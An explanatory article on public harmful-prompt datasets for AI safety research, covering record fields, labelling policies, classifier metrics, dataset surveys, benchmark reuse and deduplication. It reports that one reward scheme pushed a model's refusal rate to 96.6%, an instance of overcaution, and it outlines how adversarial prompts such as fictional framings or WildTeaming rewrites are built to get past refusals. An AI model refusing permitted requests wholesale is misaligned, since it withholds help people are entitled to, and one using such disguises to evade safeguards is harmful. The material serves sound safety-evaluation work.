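# Public harmful-prompt datasets for AI safety research: composition, licensing and gated access

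## What harmful-prompt datasets are and what they are used for

A harmful-prompt dataset is a collection of prompts, the kind of requests people type to a chatbot, that an AI system should refuse or flag. It usually also includes harmless prompts for contrast. Some of the harmful prompts ask for help with fraud or building a weapon, while the harmless ones ask about topics such as cooking, computer code or history. Researchers use these datasets to test whether a chatbot refuses what it should and to train guard classifiers, which are models that label a prompt or response as harmful or harmless. A company can then block whatever its classifier flags.

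Some collections are thousands of times larger than others. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) contains 179 prompts about weapons and malicious code. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced WildGuardMix, which has 92,000 labelled examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) describes guard classifiers trained on more than 1.19 million examples.

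### The anatomy of a record

Most of these datasets are tables with one row, or record, per prompt. An invented record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "How can I read my flatmate's letters without her noticing?" | The request itself |
| Response (optional) | A polite refusal | What some model answered |
| Harm label | Prompt harmful, response harmless | A verdict under the dataset's policy |
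| Category | Privacy | An entry in the taxonomy, the dataset's list of harm categories |
| Adversarial flag | No | Whether the wording tries to get past a model's refusals |
| Source | Hired annotator | Where the prompt came from |

Few published datasets fill every field. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, has 16,880 prompts without a response and 17,368 with one. ToxicChat, a set of real conversations described in *DynaGuard* (2025), has a yes-or-no harm label and a separate label for attempts to trick the model, but no harm categories. Ghosh and colleagues report that WildGuardMix's training data also lacks categories. They argue that categories matter in a product because the software around the model usually has to tell users why it blocked a request. *GLiGuard* (2026), a guard classifier trained on the WildGuardMix training data,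 uses categories that GPT-4.1 generated afterwards.

The harm label needs the most careful reading because it can apply to the prompt, the response or the whole exchange. Aegis2.0's annotators judged whole exchanges, and Ghosh and colleagues used that verdict as the prompt's label. When the annotators had voted an exchange unsafe, three language models then judged the response separately, because a refusal is harmless even if the request was harmful. Rao and colleagues label whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the model refused. The refusal label is useful because a harmless response to a harmless prompt can be either an answer or a refusal. For example, a user may ask how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The model may explain the command or refuse because of the word "kill".

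Prompt labels are a poor guide to what models write. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts from four public sources to seven open models and had another model judge the 41,944 resulting prompt-response pairs. The prompt labels agreed with these judgments on 50.46% of pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06, where 0 means no better than chance. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were judged harmful, and only 18 prompts drew a harmful response from all seven models. Some of this gap arises because two of the four sources use "malicious" to mean prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a system's instructions, regardless of what it then asks for. Two people who checked 1,050 pairs also disagreed with the prompt labels about 40%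 of the time, so errors by the judging model don't explain the rest of the gap.

### Kinds of prompt

A direct prompt, called "vanilla" in many papers, states its request openly, as the question about the flatmate's letters does. An adversarial prompt disguises its request to get past a model's refusals or a classifier. For example, it might ask for a scene in a detective novel in which the hero explains, in usable detail, how to reseal an envelope. Adversarial prompts can also be benign. Among the records without responses in Rao and colleagues' training data, 11,411 adversarial prompts are benign and 11,289 are harmful. Without the benign ones, a classifier could learn to treat any elaborate role-play as a sign of harm.

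Other terms describe where a prompt came from, so a single prompt can be both synthetic and adversarial. In-the-wild prompts come from real users' conversations with a chatbot, while synthetic prompts come from a language model. Real conversations show how people phrase things, but they cover topics unevenly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, draws on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chats, and reports that the harmful prompts there cluster heavily in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation. Synthetic prompts can fill in the rarer topics but may not resemble what people type, a limitation Rao and colleagues acknowledge in their own data.

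Contrastive benign prompts are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in wording or topic. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the pair "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", which should keep a classifier from treating the verb "make" as evidence of harm. Similarly, a harmless question about the history of a massacre should keep it from treating a grim topic as evidence of harm.

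### What researchers use them for

The simplest use of these datasets is to test whether a model refuses harmful requests. A researcher sends each prompt to the model, and a person or a second model judges whether the answer complies. Covering many kinds of harm matters more than having many prompts. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* uses 200 harmful prompts, 132 from the benchmark SORRY-Bench and 68 from real chats, with at least ten in each of 14 hazard categories. A fair test also needs harmless prompts, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

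Training a guard classifier takes thousands of harmful and benign examples. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) uses 13,000 harmful prompts from an Anthropic collection and 13,000 benign ones from AlpacaEval for training, and prompts from three other datasets for testing. A trained classifier can screen a chatbot's traffic. Rao and colleagues tested this with 2,000 harmful and 250 benign adversarial prompts. Checking prompts and responses with WildGuard reduced the chatbot's compliance with harmful prompts from 79.8% without a filter to 2.4%, and raised refusals of benign prompts from zero to 0.4%, or one prompt in 250.

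A probe is a much smaller classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, as input instead of the text. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran 105,000 samples from 18 datasets through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the activation vector **h** at the last token (word fragment) of each user message. Logistic regression then learns a vector of weights **w**, one for each number in **h**, and a constant *b*. It estimates the probability that the prompt is malicious as σ(**w**·**h** + *b*), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The datasets supply only texts and labels, so a probe for a different model needs new activations.

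Safety training changes the chatbot itself. Ai2, the institute behind WildGuard, offers WildJailbreak, with 262,000 examples, for safety training and WildGuardMix for moderation. The Qwen Team used harmful prompts from WildJailbreak to train a small model by reinforcement learning, in which answers earn a numerical reward. When the reward depended only on whether Qwen3Guard judged an answer safe, the model's safety score in its ordinary mode rose from 64.7% to 100%, and its refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6%. Most of the test prompts were harmful, so many of those refusals were defensible. But training on much the same prompts with a reward that also favoured helpfulness and penalised refusals produced a safety score of 98.1% with a refusal rate of only 5.3%.

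A dataset made for one of these jobs can be unsuitable for another, most obviously because of its size. Hollinsworth and colleagues call their 179 prompts "numerous enough for evaluation (but not training)". Adding more prompts of the same kind would not make the set suitable for training, because a classifier that saw only harmful prompts could flag all text without making an error in training. The labels can also be wrong for the new use. Someone who mistakes an injection dataset for a harm dataset will train a classifier to detect injections instead of harm.

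A dataset built for one test of refusal can be poorly suited to another. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to a prompt in the StrongREJECT benchmark that requests a bot to automate hate speech on social media. Without the word "hate", the request becomes acceptable, but the answer is still useful to the original asker. An attack that rewords such prompts will therefore look powerful even if it extracts no intrinsically dangerous information from the model. Their own prompts request only information with no legitimate use, so they suit tests of catastrophic misuse but are of little use for testing how a model handles borderline requests.

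### Measuring a classifier

Suppose that a guard classifier screens 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless prompts (900) | 90 | 810 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, 80 of 170, or 47%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which gives 0.59, closer to the lower of the two. Accuracy is the share of all prompts that it classifies correctly, here 89%, but a classifier that flagged nothing would score 90%. For this reason, Google's machine-learning course advises against using accuracy for imbalanced data.

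Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of prompts. If the same classifier is run on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, with recall and false positive rate unchanged, it flags 400 of the harmful prompts and 50 of the harmless ones. Precision rises to 89% and F1 to 0.84, though the classifier is no better than before. Real traffic seldom has the roughly even mix of harmful and harmless prompts that is common in test sets.

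On the corpus that Mishra and colleagues built, WildGuard read only the prompts and flagged 84% of the exchanges in which the model went on to write something harmful. But only 6% of the exchanges it flagged contained a harmful answer. Harmful exchanges made up just 3.56% of the test, and WildGuard was judging requests while the labels described answers, so this figure doesn't measure how well WildGuard identifies harmful prompts. It does indicate how many of a company's blocks would be unnecessary if it screened only prompts to prevent harmful answers.

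All these figures assume a fixed threshold. A classifier usually gives each prompt a score, and its operator decides how high the score must be to flag the prompt. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. Google's *Classification* lesson defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here a harmful prompt, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Fomin's probe reached 0.996 when its training and test prompts came from the same datasets. A high AUC does not indicate where to set the threshold, and Google recommends AUC mainly for data with classes of roughly equal size.

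### Harmful under which policy?

These measures can be no better than the labels, and the labels depend on a policy. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that many datasets label medical advice and arguments for extreme political opinions as harmful, although some developers want their models to provide both. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a guard classifier with a single built-in policy, calls what counts as unsafe "a product decision". Its labels follow the conventions of their source datasets, and the paper advises operators with a different policy to relabel the data and retune the model.

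Qwen3Guard provides the best evidence that this matters in practice. It sorts text into safe, unsafe and "controversial", and an operator can count the controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On prompts from the first Aegis dataset, the largest version scores an F1 of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, loose mode does better, scoring 81.3% against 68.8% for strict mode. Random labelling errors would lower both scores but would be unlikely to reverse their order, so the two datasets very probably use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* suggests that this is because some makers let borderline prompts through and trust the model to answer safely, while others want to block risky prompts before they reach the model.

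Published rankings have the same problem. The Qwen Team's headline average of 90.0% uses whichever mode scored better on each of seven test sets. With either mode used for all seven, the same model averages about 86%, just under the 87.0% of a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. An operator who has to pick one policy should expect a result closer to 86%.

Some dataset makers try to record the disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues let annotators mark a case "Needs Caution", which users of the data can treat as safe or unsafe. *DT-Guard* (2026) relabels a pool of public data because the original datasets used different criteria, and labels 5.51% of its training set "borderline". Another approach is to give the classifier the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard takes a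 written policy as input along with the text, so a developer can revise the policy without retraining. Datasets are still useful, because OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

Dataset builders therefore have to decide what to include, how others may use the data, and who may download it. These choices affect one another. Ghosh and colleagues rule out WildGuardMix for commercial training because GPT-4 generated 85% of its training data. They took many of their own responses from Mistral-7B, whose terms allow such use. Rao and colleagues worried that their collection could help someone produce harmful content, so they planned to release it only to people who accept a terms-of-use agreement.

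## What surveys of the published datasets show

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. The datasets date from June 2018 to December 2024.

### Which datasets count

The review covers only text datasets that are publicly available on GitHub or Hugging Face, in any language and under any licence. Each entry had to work as a prompt, so the review includes multiple-choice questions and unfinished sentences as well as chat messages. It excludes datasets for image, audio and code-writing models, as well as tests of general ability.

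The review's definition of safety covers harmful requests and attempts to get past a model's refusals, but also social bias, moral values and habits such as flattering the user. Of the 144 datasets, 33 measure bias and 23 concern values, together 39% of the total. Few of these are likely to contain harmful prompts. HolisticBias, for example, consists of 26 stock sentences with about 600 descriptions of people inserted into them. The other 88 are more relevant, but some test flattery or the handling of private information, so the review contains fewer than 88 harmful-prompt datasets.

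Röttger and colleagues started with 44 datasets they already knew, put the list on a website in January 2024 and advertised it on Twitter and Reddit. Other researchers suggested 51 more. The team then followed the references in the papers behind all 95, and did the same for each new find, which added another 49. Two authors checked every candidate. They note that a keyword search for terms such as "language model", "safety" and "dataset" returns thousands of papers and still misses relevant datasets whose papers never mention safety. Their own method depends on who knows and cites whom, so it could easily miss datasets by researchers outside those networks, and the team thinks it probably missed some.

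Nine of the datasets date from 2020 or earlier, 16 from 2021 and 17 from 2022. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the annual number rose to 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024.

### What the datasets contain

| Finding | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For evaluation only | 112 of 144 | 77.8% |
| English only | 113 of 144 | 78.5% |
| Hand-written | 70 of 144 | 48.6% |
| Fully synthetic, among those since 2023 | 21 of 102 | 20.6% |
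| Wholly or partly reused data, 2023 | 10 of 43 | 23.3% |
| Wholly or partly reused data, 2024 | 34 of 59 | 57.6% |

All these figures include the bias and values datasets, so they can be misleading about harmful prompts. For example, sentence templates account for 26 of the 144 datasets, or 18%, but 16 of those 26 test for bias. Among the 111 datasets with other purposes, the share is 9%. The review gives no such breakdown for most of its other counts.

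Researchers mostly wrote the hand-written datasets for their own papers, so a small group decided what a harmful request sounds like. Very few datasets contain natural conversations between users and chatbots. Röttger and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, because neither templates nor language models clearly reproduce the messiness of real use. They also found 13 datasets since August 2023 designed to bypass a model's refusals. These may resemble how a skilled attacker behaves, but they reveal little about vulnerable people who ask for something dangerous without meaning harm.

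The datasets also cover topics unevenly. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to sort 3,656 prompts from ten earlier datasets into 44 categories. Fraud, sexual content, social stereotypes and computer intrusion had many prompts, while self-harm had roughly a third as many as fraud. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grouped the prompts of five open datasets by meaning and found six clusters of harm. One of the five, WildGuardMix, did emphasize self-harm, though, and a dataset from the company Gretel emphasized privacy. The clusters were only partly separate, with a silhouette score of 0.470 on a scale where 1 means cleanly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones. Prompt length also differed significantly between the datasets, so a classifier trained on a mixture could learn to rely on length instead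 of harm.

Developers used only a small part of the published datasets. Röttger and colleagues looked at the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on a public leaderboard in July 2024. Sixteen reported some safety testing, and 11 of those relied at least partly on undisclosed data. Across all 29 releases, developers used 14 open datasets. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats human falsehoods, and BBQ, which tests for social bias, were the two most common, though neither is a collection of harmful prompts.

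### Catalogues since 2024

The newest large catalogue, *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), shows a different trend from SafetyPrompts. It lists 195 safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026, with a peak of 57 in 2023, a fall of 18% in 2024 and a steeper fall in 2025. Solanke interprets this as a shift in the field from making benchmarks to curating them. But an 18% fall implies about 47 benchmarks in 2024, while SafetyPrompts, a smaller list, has 59 datasets for that year. The two catalogues use different definitions, and recent work may take time to reach any catalogue, so the decline could be a result of what Solanke included.

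On other points the surveys agree fairly well. In the newer catalogue, 165 of the 195 benchmarks (85%) are in English only and 170 (87%) are only for evaluation. These shares are higher than in SafetyPrompts, but a list of benchmarks naturally has fewer training sets, so the difference doesn't show a change over time. Solanke also classes 137 of the GitHub repositories as stale, which matters if code no longer runs but matters less for a fixed list of prompts, unless the harms or the slang have changed.

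Some researchers have started merging existing datasets. *RedBench* combines 37 benchmark datasets into one collection of 29,362 samples, sorted into 22 risk categories and 19 domains. It contains both attack prompts and refusal prompts. The common taxonomy lets researchers compare results on a topic such as fraud without reconciling 37 sets of labels, but it doesn't show how many of the 37 sources drew on each other.

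### Languages other than English

*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 papers from June 2021 to June 2025. The datasets in them cover 111 languages, but most appear rarely. Chinese occurs in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese and Tagalog occur once each. About 90% of the datasets include at least one language from the best-resourced group, and fewer than 8% include a language with almost no digital presence.

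Many of these datasets consist of prompts translated from English, often by machine and without human review. Translation can change the meaning or introduce grammatical errors, and the prompts still reflect what English-speaking countries consider dangerous. A Hindi dataset may therefore include prompts about American gun law but omit requests that would be harmful in India because of local political or religious tensions.

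Of the studies the team analysed, 33 assessed only the model's response, three only the prompt and two both. Anyone building a guard classifier will therefore find fewer labels for non-English prompts than the number of datasets suggests.

Krasnodębska and colleagues stopped screening Google Scholar results at the tenth page, and say they omitted papers on a single language, although ten of the datasets they describe cover only one. Their figures therefore can't show how many Arabic or Korean collections exist. They also took 19 candidate papers from the SafetyPrompts review, so the two surveys are not fully independent.

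### Shared seeds and independent tests

The rise in reuse is the SafetyPrompts finding that matters most for interpreting safety results. Of the 34 datasets from 2024 that reused older data, ten took all their entries from earlier datasets and 24 took some. Röttger and colleagues see this as a sign of a maturing field. There is a good case for that view, since reuse saves labour and lets later teams drop vague or unanswerable prompts. But reuse also makes benchmarks less independent. If a model refuses the prompts in two benchmarks built from the same seed prompts, the second result adds less evidence than it appears to.

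Overlap between two benchmarks makes their average score less precise. Suppose each benchmark has *n* prompts, *m* of them shared, and a model responds to a shared prompt the same way both times. Averaging the two scores counts every shared prompt twice. If all prompts are equally likely to draw a harmful answer, independently of one another, the average is only as precise as a score from 2*n*²/(*n* + *m*) separate prompts. With 100 prompts in each benchmark and 45 shared, that is about 138 prompts instead of 200, and with complete overlap it is 100.

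Datasets derived from the same source can share a flaw even when they have no exact prompts in common, a worse problem that the formula leaves out. Every harmful prompt in AdvBench, a 2023 benchmark, is a command. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which models responded differently when the same request was phrased as a question. Any number of datasets of rewritten AdvBench commands could miss that weakness.

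Many later datasets build on AdvBench. According to *UnifiedBench* (de Sá, de Senna and colleagues, 2026), AdvBench's makers wrote some examples by hand and had an uncensored language model produce 520 harmful instructions from them. HarmBench extended AdvBench in 2024 with its own behaviours, the term these benchmarks use for harmful tasks. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) then took 18 of its 100 harmful behaviours from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the competition that fed into it, and its makers wrote the other 55. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced 313 prompts, of which 70% were new and about 10% came from AdvBench.

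SORRY-Bench is a later branch. Its nine collectors received the 3,656 older prompts, including those from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, as a bank to select from and modify. They wrote new prompts where the bank ran short. Of the resulting 440 prompts, 26 are identical to an older one. Xie and colleagues also measured how many words each prompt shares with its nearest predecessor, using Jaccard similarity:

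*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Here *A* and *B* are the sets of words in the two prompts, so the measure is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. The average similarity was 44.5%, and 75 of the 440 prompts scored above 80%. This supports the team's view that much of SORRY-Bench is new or heavily altered. But the measure misses synonyms. "Write a fake bank letter" and "Draft a forged letter from a lender" ask for nearly the same thing but share only two of nine words, a similarity of 22%. The number of prompts based on older datasets is therefore probably higher than 75.

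Current research still draws on earlier datasets. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, for example, took most of its harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench. UnifiedBench combines all 520 AdvBench prompts with 200 from HarmBench, 80 from JailbreakBench and ten new ones, for a total of 810. De Sá and colleagues dropped 20 JailbreakBench prompts that they also found in AdvBench or HarmBench. However, JailbreakBench's own records list older sources for 45 of its prompts. The other 25 may be reworded versions or may come from the competition rather than from the 200 HarmBench prompts, so UnifiedBench could still contain some requests twice. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, estimate that over 5,700 papers cite AdvBench, HarmBench and four of their main derivatives.

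Xie and colleagues compared the published scores of 24 models and found that broadly the same models were safest on SORRY-Bench, HarmBench and three other benchmarks. Copying alone can't explain this, because too few of SORRY-Bench's prompts closely match older ones. The agreement was also loose. One version of GPT-3.5 complied with 11% of SORRY-Bench's prompts and 33% of HarmBench's. The team warns against comparing scores directly across benchmarks, since the tests use different settings and judge answers differently.

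Some training datasets also share sources. *ExpGuard* (2026), which presents a guard classifier for specialised fields, compared its dataset with three others and found close matches in meaning for 5.1% of its samples in WildGuardMix, 5.7% in the benchmark SALAD-Bench and 18.6% in BeaverTails. Both ExpGuard's dataset and BeaverTails draw on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations with human ratings. A classifier trained on BeaverTails and tested on ExpGuard's data could therefore encounter many requests similar to those in its training data, and its score would overstate how well it handles new ones.

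### From counting to judging

Röttger and colleagues did not judge the datasets' quality, because they held that a dataset's usefulness depends on its purpose. Popularity reflects things other than quality. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 benchmarks on prompt injection, refusal-breaking attacks and false statements by models. Benchmarks gathered citations faster when their authors were prominent and when the code ran as supplied, which was true of only 39% of repositories. Scores for coding standards and maintainability made no detectable difference. The study assessed code rather than prompts, so it does not show whether researchers favour datasets with better labels, but it gives a reason not to assume that they do.

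*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examines how 210 benchmarks work. It finds that 81% test only for risks that their makers had defined in advance, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, so most count a rude joke and instructions for a weapon as equal failures if both break the policy. Only 72 state which risks they leave out. A reader can find these design weaknesses in a benchmark's documentation, but finding wrong labels and repeated prompts requires examining the entries themselves.

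## How a mixed dataset is put together

Teams that build mixed datasets usually describe the process in a paper's data section or appendix. These descriptions cover much the same steps: choosing sources, converting fields, mapping categories, removing near-duplicates, relabelling, balancing the classes and keeping test data apart. They are good evidence of what a team set out to do but weaker evidence that a step worked, since a team can describe a filter without reporting how many bad prompts got through it.

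### Choosing the sources

WildGuardTrain, the training part of WildGuardMix, is one of the most fully documented mixed datasets. Rao and colleagues built it because existing guard classifiers handled direct prompts fairly well but missed many adversarial ones and were poor at recognising refusals. Public datasets had few adversarial prompts, so the team generated most of its data and took the rest from existing collections.

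| Part | Contents | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts with responses | 17,821 prompts, each with a refusal and a compliant answer | 35,642 | 41.1% |
| Synthetic prompts alone | 21,740 harmful, 14,497 benign | 36,237 | 41.8% |
| Complex responses | 1,167 refusals, 1,167 compliant answers, 1,167 prompts alone | 3,501 | 4.0% |
| In-the-wild prompts | 944 harmful, 944 benign | 1,888 | 2.2% |
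| Annotator-written prompts | 2,130 harmful, 7,361 benign | 9,491 | 10.9% |
| Total | | 86,759 | 100% |

To make the synthetic direct prompts cover many kinds of harm, Rao and colleagues divided harm into 13 subcategories, listed narrow topics under each by hand (body shaming, for example) and had GPT-4 write requests on each topic. GPT-4 also wrote contrastive benign prompts, some with alarming wording and some on sensitive topics. The team made the adversarial prompts with WildTeaming, a method that collects the tricks real users tried in two large chat collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, then rewrites a direct prompt using two to seven of those tricks.

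The paired responses are meant to teach the classifier what a refusal looks like. Each of the 17,821 prompts comes with both a refusal and a compliant answer, so the refusal label can't be predicted from the prompt alone. The complex responses were added after an early version of the classifier kept mislabelling certain answers, mostly ones that complied but included a warning or caveat. GPT-4 wrote more answers of that kind.

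Rao and colleagues added in-the-wild prompts to cover what real users ask, but these make up only about 2% of the items. Their share of distinct prompts is slightly higher, at just under 3%, because each paired synthetic prompt counts as two items. Real users had a wider indirect influence, since their tricks shaped some 31,500 adversarial prompts, but GPT-4 generated the requests inside those prompts. Annotator-written prompts broaden the mixture further. Most come from HH-RLHF, including 6,000 benign prompts from its helpfulness half.

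Generating prompts let the team control topics and proportions but made the phrasing less natural. For ClearHarm, Hollinsworth and colleagues accepted narrower coverage in exchange for labels that few people would dispute. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to suggest kinds of request that a model should refuse, and chose five: biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. In the same conversation, they asked for examples and told the model to avoid dual-use questions, whose answers also have legitimate uses. They also asked for the same mix of grammatical forms in every category, so that differences in a model's results between categories would not come from the phrasing. All 179 prompts are harmful, so there were no conflicting labels to reconcile. However, they do not describe checking each prompt afterward, so the exclusion of dual-use questions depends largely on Claude's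 judgment.

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 55 public datasets into GuardSet, which has about 208,000 queries. Almost every source supplies only harmful or only harmless prompts. The harmless prompts include 5,000 school mathematics problems and thousands of trivia and reading-comprehension questions, while the harmful ones come from collections of attacks and toxic text. This is an easy way to get breadth, but a classifier could do well on such data by learning to recognise mathematics. One source can also make up a large share of the data, as WildJailbreak does with 70,000 of the 200,314 training examples.

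### One format and one taxonomy

Sources name and arrange their fields differently, so the next step is to put the records in a common format. For *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) merged seven public sources to test whether reasoning models write harmful content before giving a safe-looking answer. They copied each request into a single prompt column, added a column for the source and kept any existing category or attack type. They then dropped prompts that were empty, not in English, extremely short or too long. The language filter makes the answers easier to judge but limits the results to English.

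*Shieldstral* (2026) describes the same conversion for about 54.1 million samples, 45.2 million of them open-source text. Each sample becomes an instruction, a query and a document. This common format lets one classifier learn from prompt, response and refusal labels together.

Labels can still differ in meaning after datasets are converted to a common format. In the prompt pool of Mishra and colleagues, for example, "malicious" covers both harmful instructions and prompt injections. They released each prompt's source alongside its label, so a later user can separate the two without rereading the prompts.

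Merging the harm categories of different datasets is harder than merging their columns. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples from nine datasets. Aegis 2.0 supplied the most samples (9,219), followed by WildGuardMix (6,939). The smallest source, R-Judge, supplied 632 records of AI agents using tools. Some sources had only a yes-or-no label, and others had different names for similar harms. The team first merged similar categories, such as WildGuardMix's "violence and physical harm" and a BeaverTails category that covers violence and aiding and abetting it, which left 19. They then combined categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, to reach 15.

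Merging categories gives the combined category more examples but removes distinctions that some users need. A company with separate rules for hate speech and discrimination can't use GuardZoo's combined label to tell them apart. Some categories are still small after merging, with 70 samples that have child abuse as their only category, compared with 2,259 for hate speech, discrimination and harassment. A sample can belong to several categories, and 35% of the unsafe ones do.

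A taxonomy designed together with the data can also fit it poorly. In WildGuardTrain, about 35% of the harmful adversarial items fall under "other harms", compared with 2% of the harmful direct ones. Rao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

A mixed dataset can be built without a shared list of categories. Huang and colleagues reduce every label to harmful or harmless and have a language model, DeepSeek-R1, write an explanation that gives the detail. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) keeps each source's own categories: 13 for Aegis, 14 for BeaverTails and 19 for PKU-SafeRLHF. Each training row pairs a text with the definition of one category, and the label records whether the text violates it. A "no" always refers to a category from the text's own source. The people who labelled BeaverTails never considered the PKU-SafeRLHF categories, so a missing label for one of those would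 not mean that the harm was absent. However, measuring how much of the whole mixture concerns fraud, for example, requires first deciding which categories correspond.

### Removing near-duplicates

Merged sources often repeat one another, and most methods for finding the repeats start from Jaccard similarity, the word-overlap measure from the SORRY-Bench comparison. It also works on short runs of words, called n-grams. Consider two prompts:

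- A: "How can I read my flatmate's letters"
- B: "How can I read my flatmate's emails"

Each has seven words and therefore five runs of three words, or 3-grams. They share four of these and have six distinct ones between them, so *J* = 4/6, or about 0.67.

Calculating this for every pair takes too long in a large collection. Li and colleagues ended up with about 43,000 prompts, which form some 924 million pairs. MinHash replaces each prompt with a short list of numbers that is much quicker to compare. A hash function assigns every 3-gram a number that is effectively random but always the same for the same 3-gram. For each prompt, MinHash keeps only the smallest number. Here are two hash functions with invented values:

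| 3-gram | In A | In B | Hash 1 | Hash 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| how can I | Yes | Yes | 52 | 31 |
| can I read | Yes | Yes | 17 | 64 |
| I read my | Yes | Yes | 88 | 45 |
| read my flatmate's | Yes | Yes | 39 | 70 |
| my flatmate's letters | Yes | No | 61 | 12 |
| my flatmate's emails | No | Yes | 74 | 93 |

Under the first function, the smallest number is 17 for both prompts, so they match. Under the second, it is 12 for A and 31 for B, so they don't. Each of the six 3-grams is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the prompts match exactly when that 3-gram is one of the four they share. The probability of a match is therefore 4/6, which equals the Jaccard similarity *J*. With 100 hash functions, the prompts should match on about 67, and the fraction of matches estimates *J* with a standard error of about 0.05.

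A second technique, locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), avoids comparing most pairs. For example, it can split the 100 numbers into 20 groups of five and compare two prompts only if they match on all five numbers in at least one group. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − *J*⁵)²⁰, which is about 94% for prompts A and B but under 1% for two prompts with a similarity of 0.2.

Deduplication also requires choosing a similarity threshold. Rao and colleagues used 0.5 on 3-grams. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, counted prompts as near-duplicates at 0.8 or above. If both teams measured similarity as in the example, the first would treat A and B as duplicates and the second would not. A low threshold removes more repetition but can also remove useful contrasts. "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" share two of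 four 3-grams, a similarity of 0.5, and a filter that dropped one of them would break up a pair that teaches a classifier the difference. Rao and colleagues record deduplicating only their synthetic direct harmful prompts, so that step would not have removed contrastive prompts or repeats in other parts of the dataset.

When prompts are adversarial, a similarity filter can delete distinct requests and keep repeated ones. If two unrelated seven-word requests each sit in the middle of the same 200-word role-play, the full prompts have a 3-gram similarity of about 0.92, and the filter will probably delete one. If the same request appears in two different role-plays, the filter will probably keep both. This behaviour suited Li and colleagues, who wanted to thin out repeated attack templates. To count distinct harmful requests, a team would need to compare the requests before disguising them.

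Matching 3-grams also misses paraphrases, such as the two requests for a forged bank letter in the previous section, which have no 3-gram in common. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a paper on checking factual claims, addresses this by also comparing meaning. A model turns each text into a vector, and the filter removes any training text whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 with one it has already kept. This catches more paraphrases but could make the bomb and cake problem worse, since a harmful prompt and its benign counterpart are often close in meaning too.

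Methods for ordinary web text don't always suit short prompts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-stage filter for duplicates in a language model's training data: exact matching, then MinHash, then a count of the edits separating the candidates. To protect its tests, the team also removes any training document that contains at least 30% of a test item's distinct 13-grams (runs of 13 tokens). A prompt with fewer than 13 tokens has no 13-grams, so the 13-gram check would miss even an exact copy.

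### Relabelling

After merging, a team can keep the original labels, convert them to its own categories or assign new ones. Keeping them takes the least work but preserves every disagreement between the sources' policies. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark of 183,977 samples that include images and audio, converts labels directly where a source's categories fit its own and uses a model to relabel the rest. People then correct the relabelled samples with low agreement.

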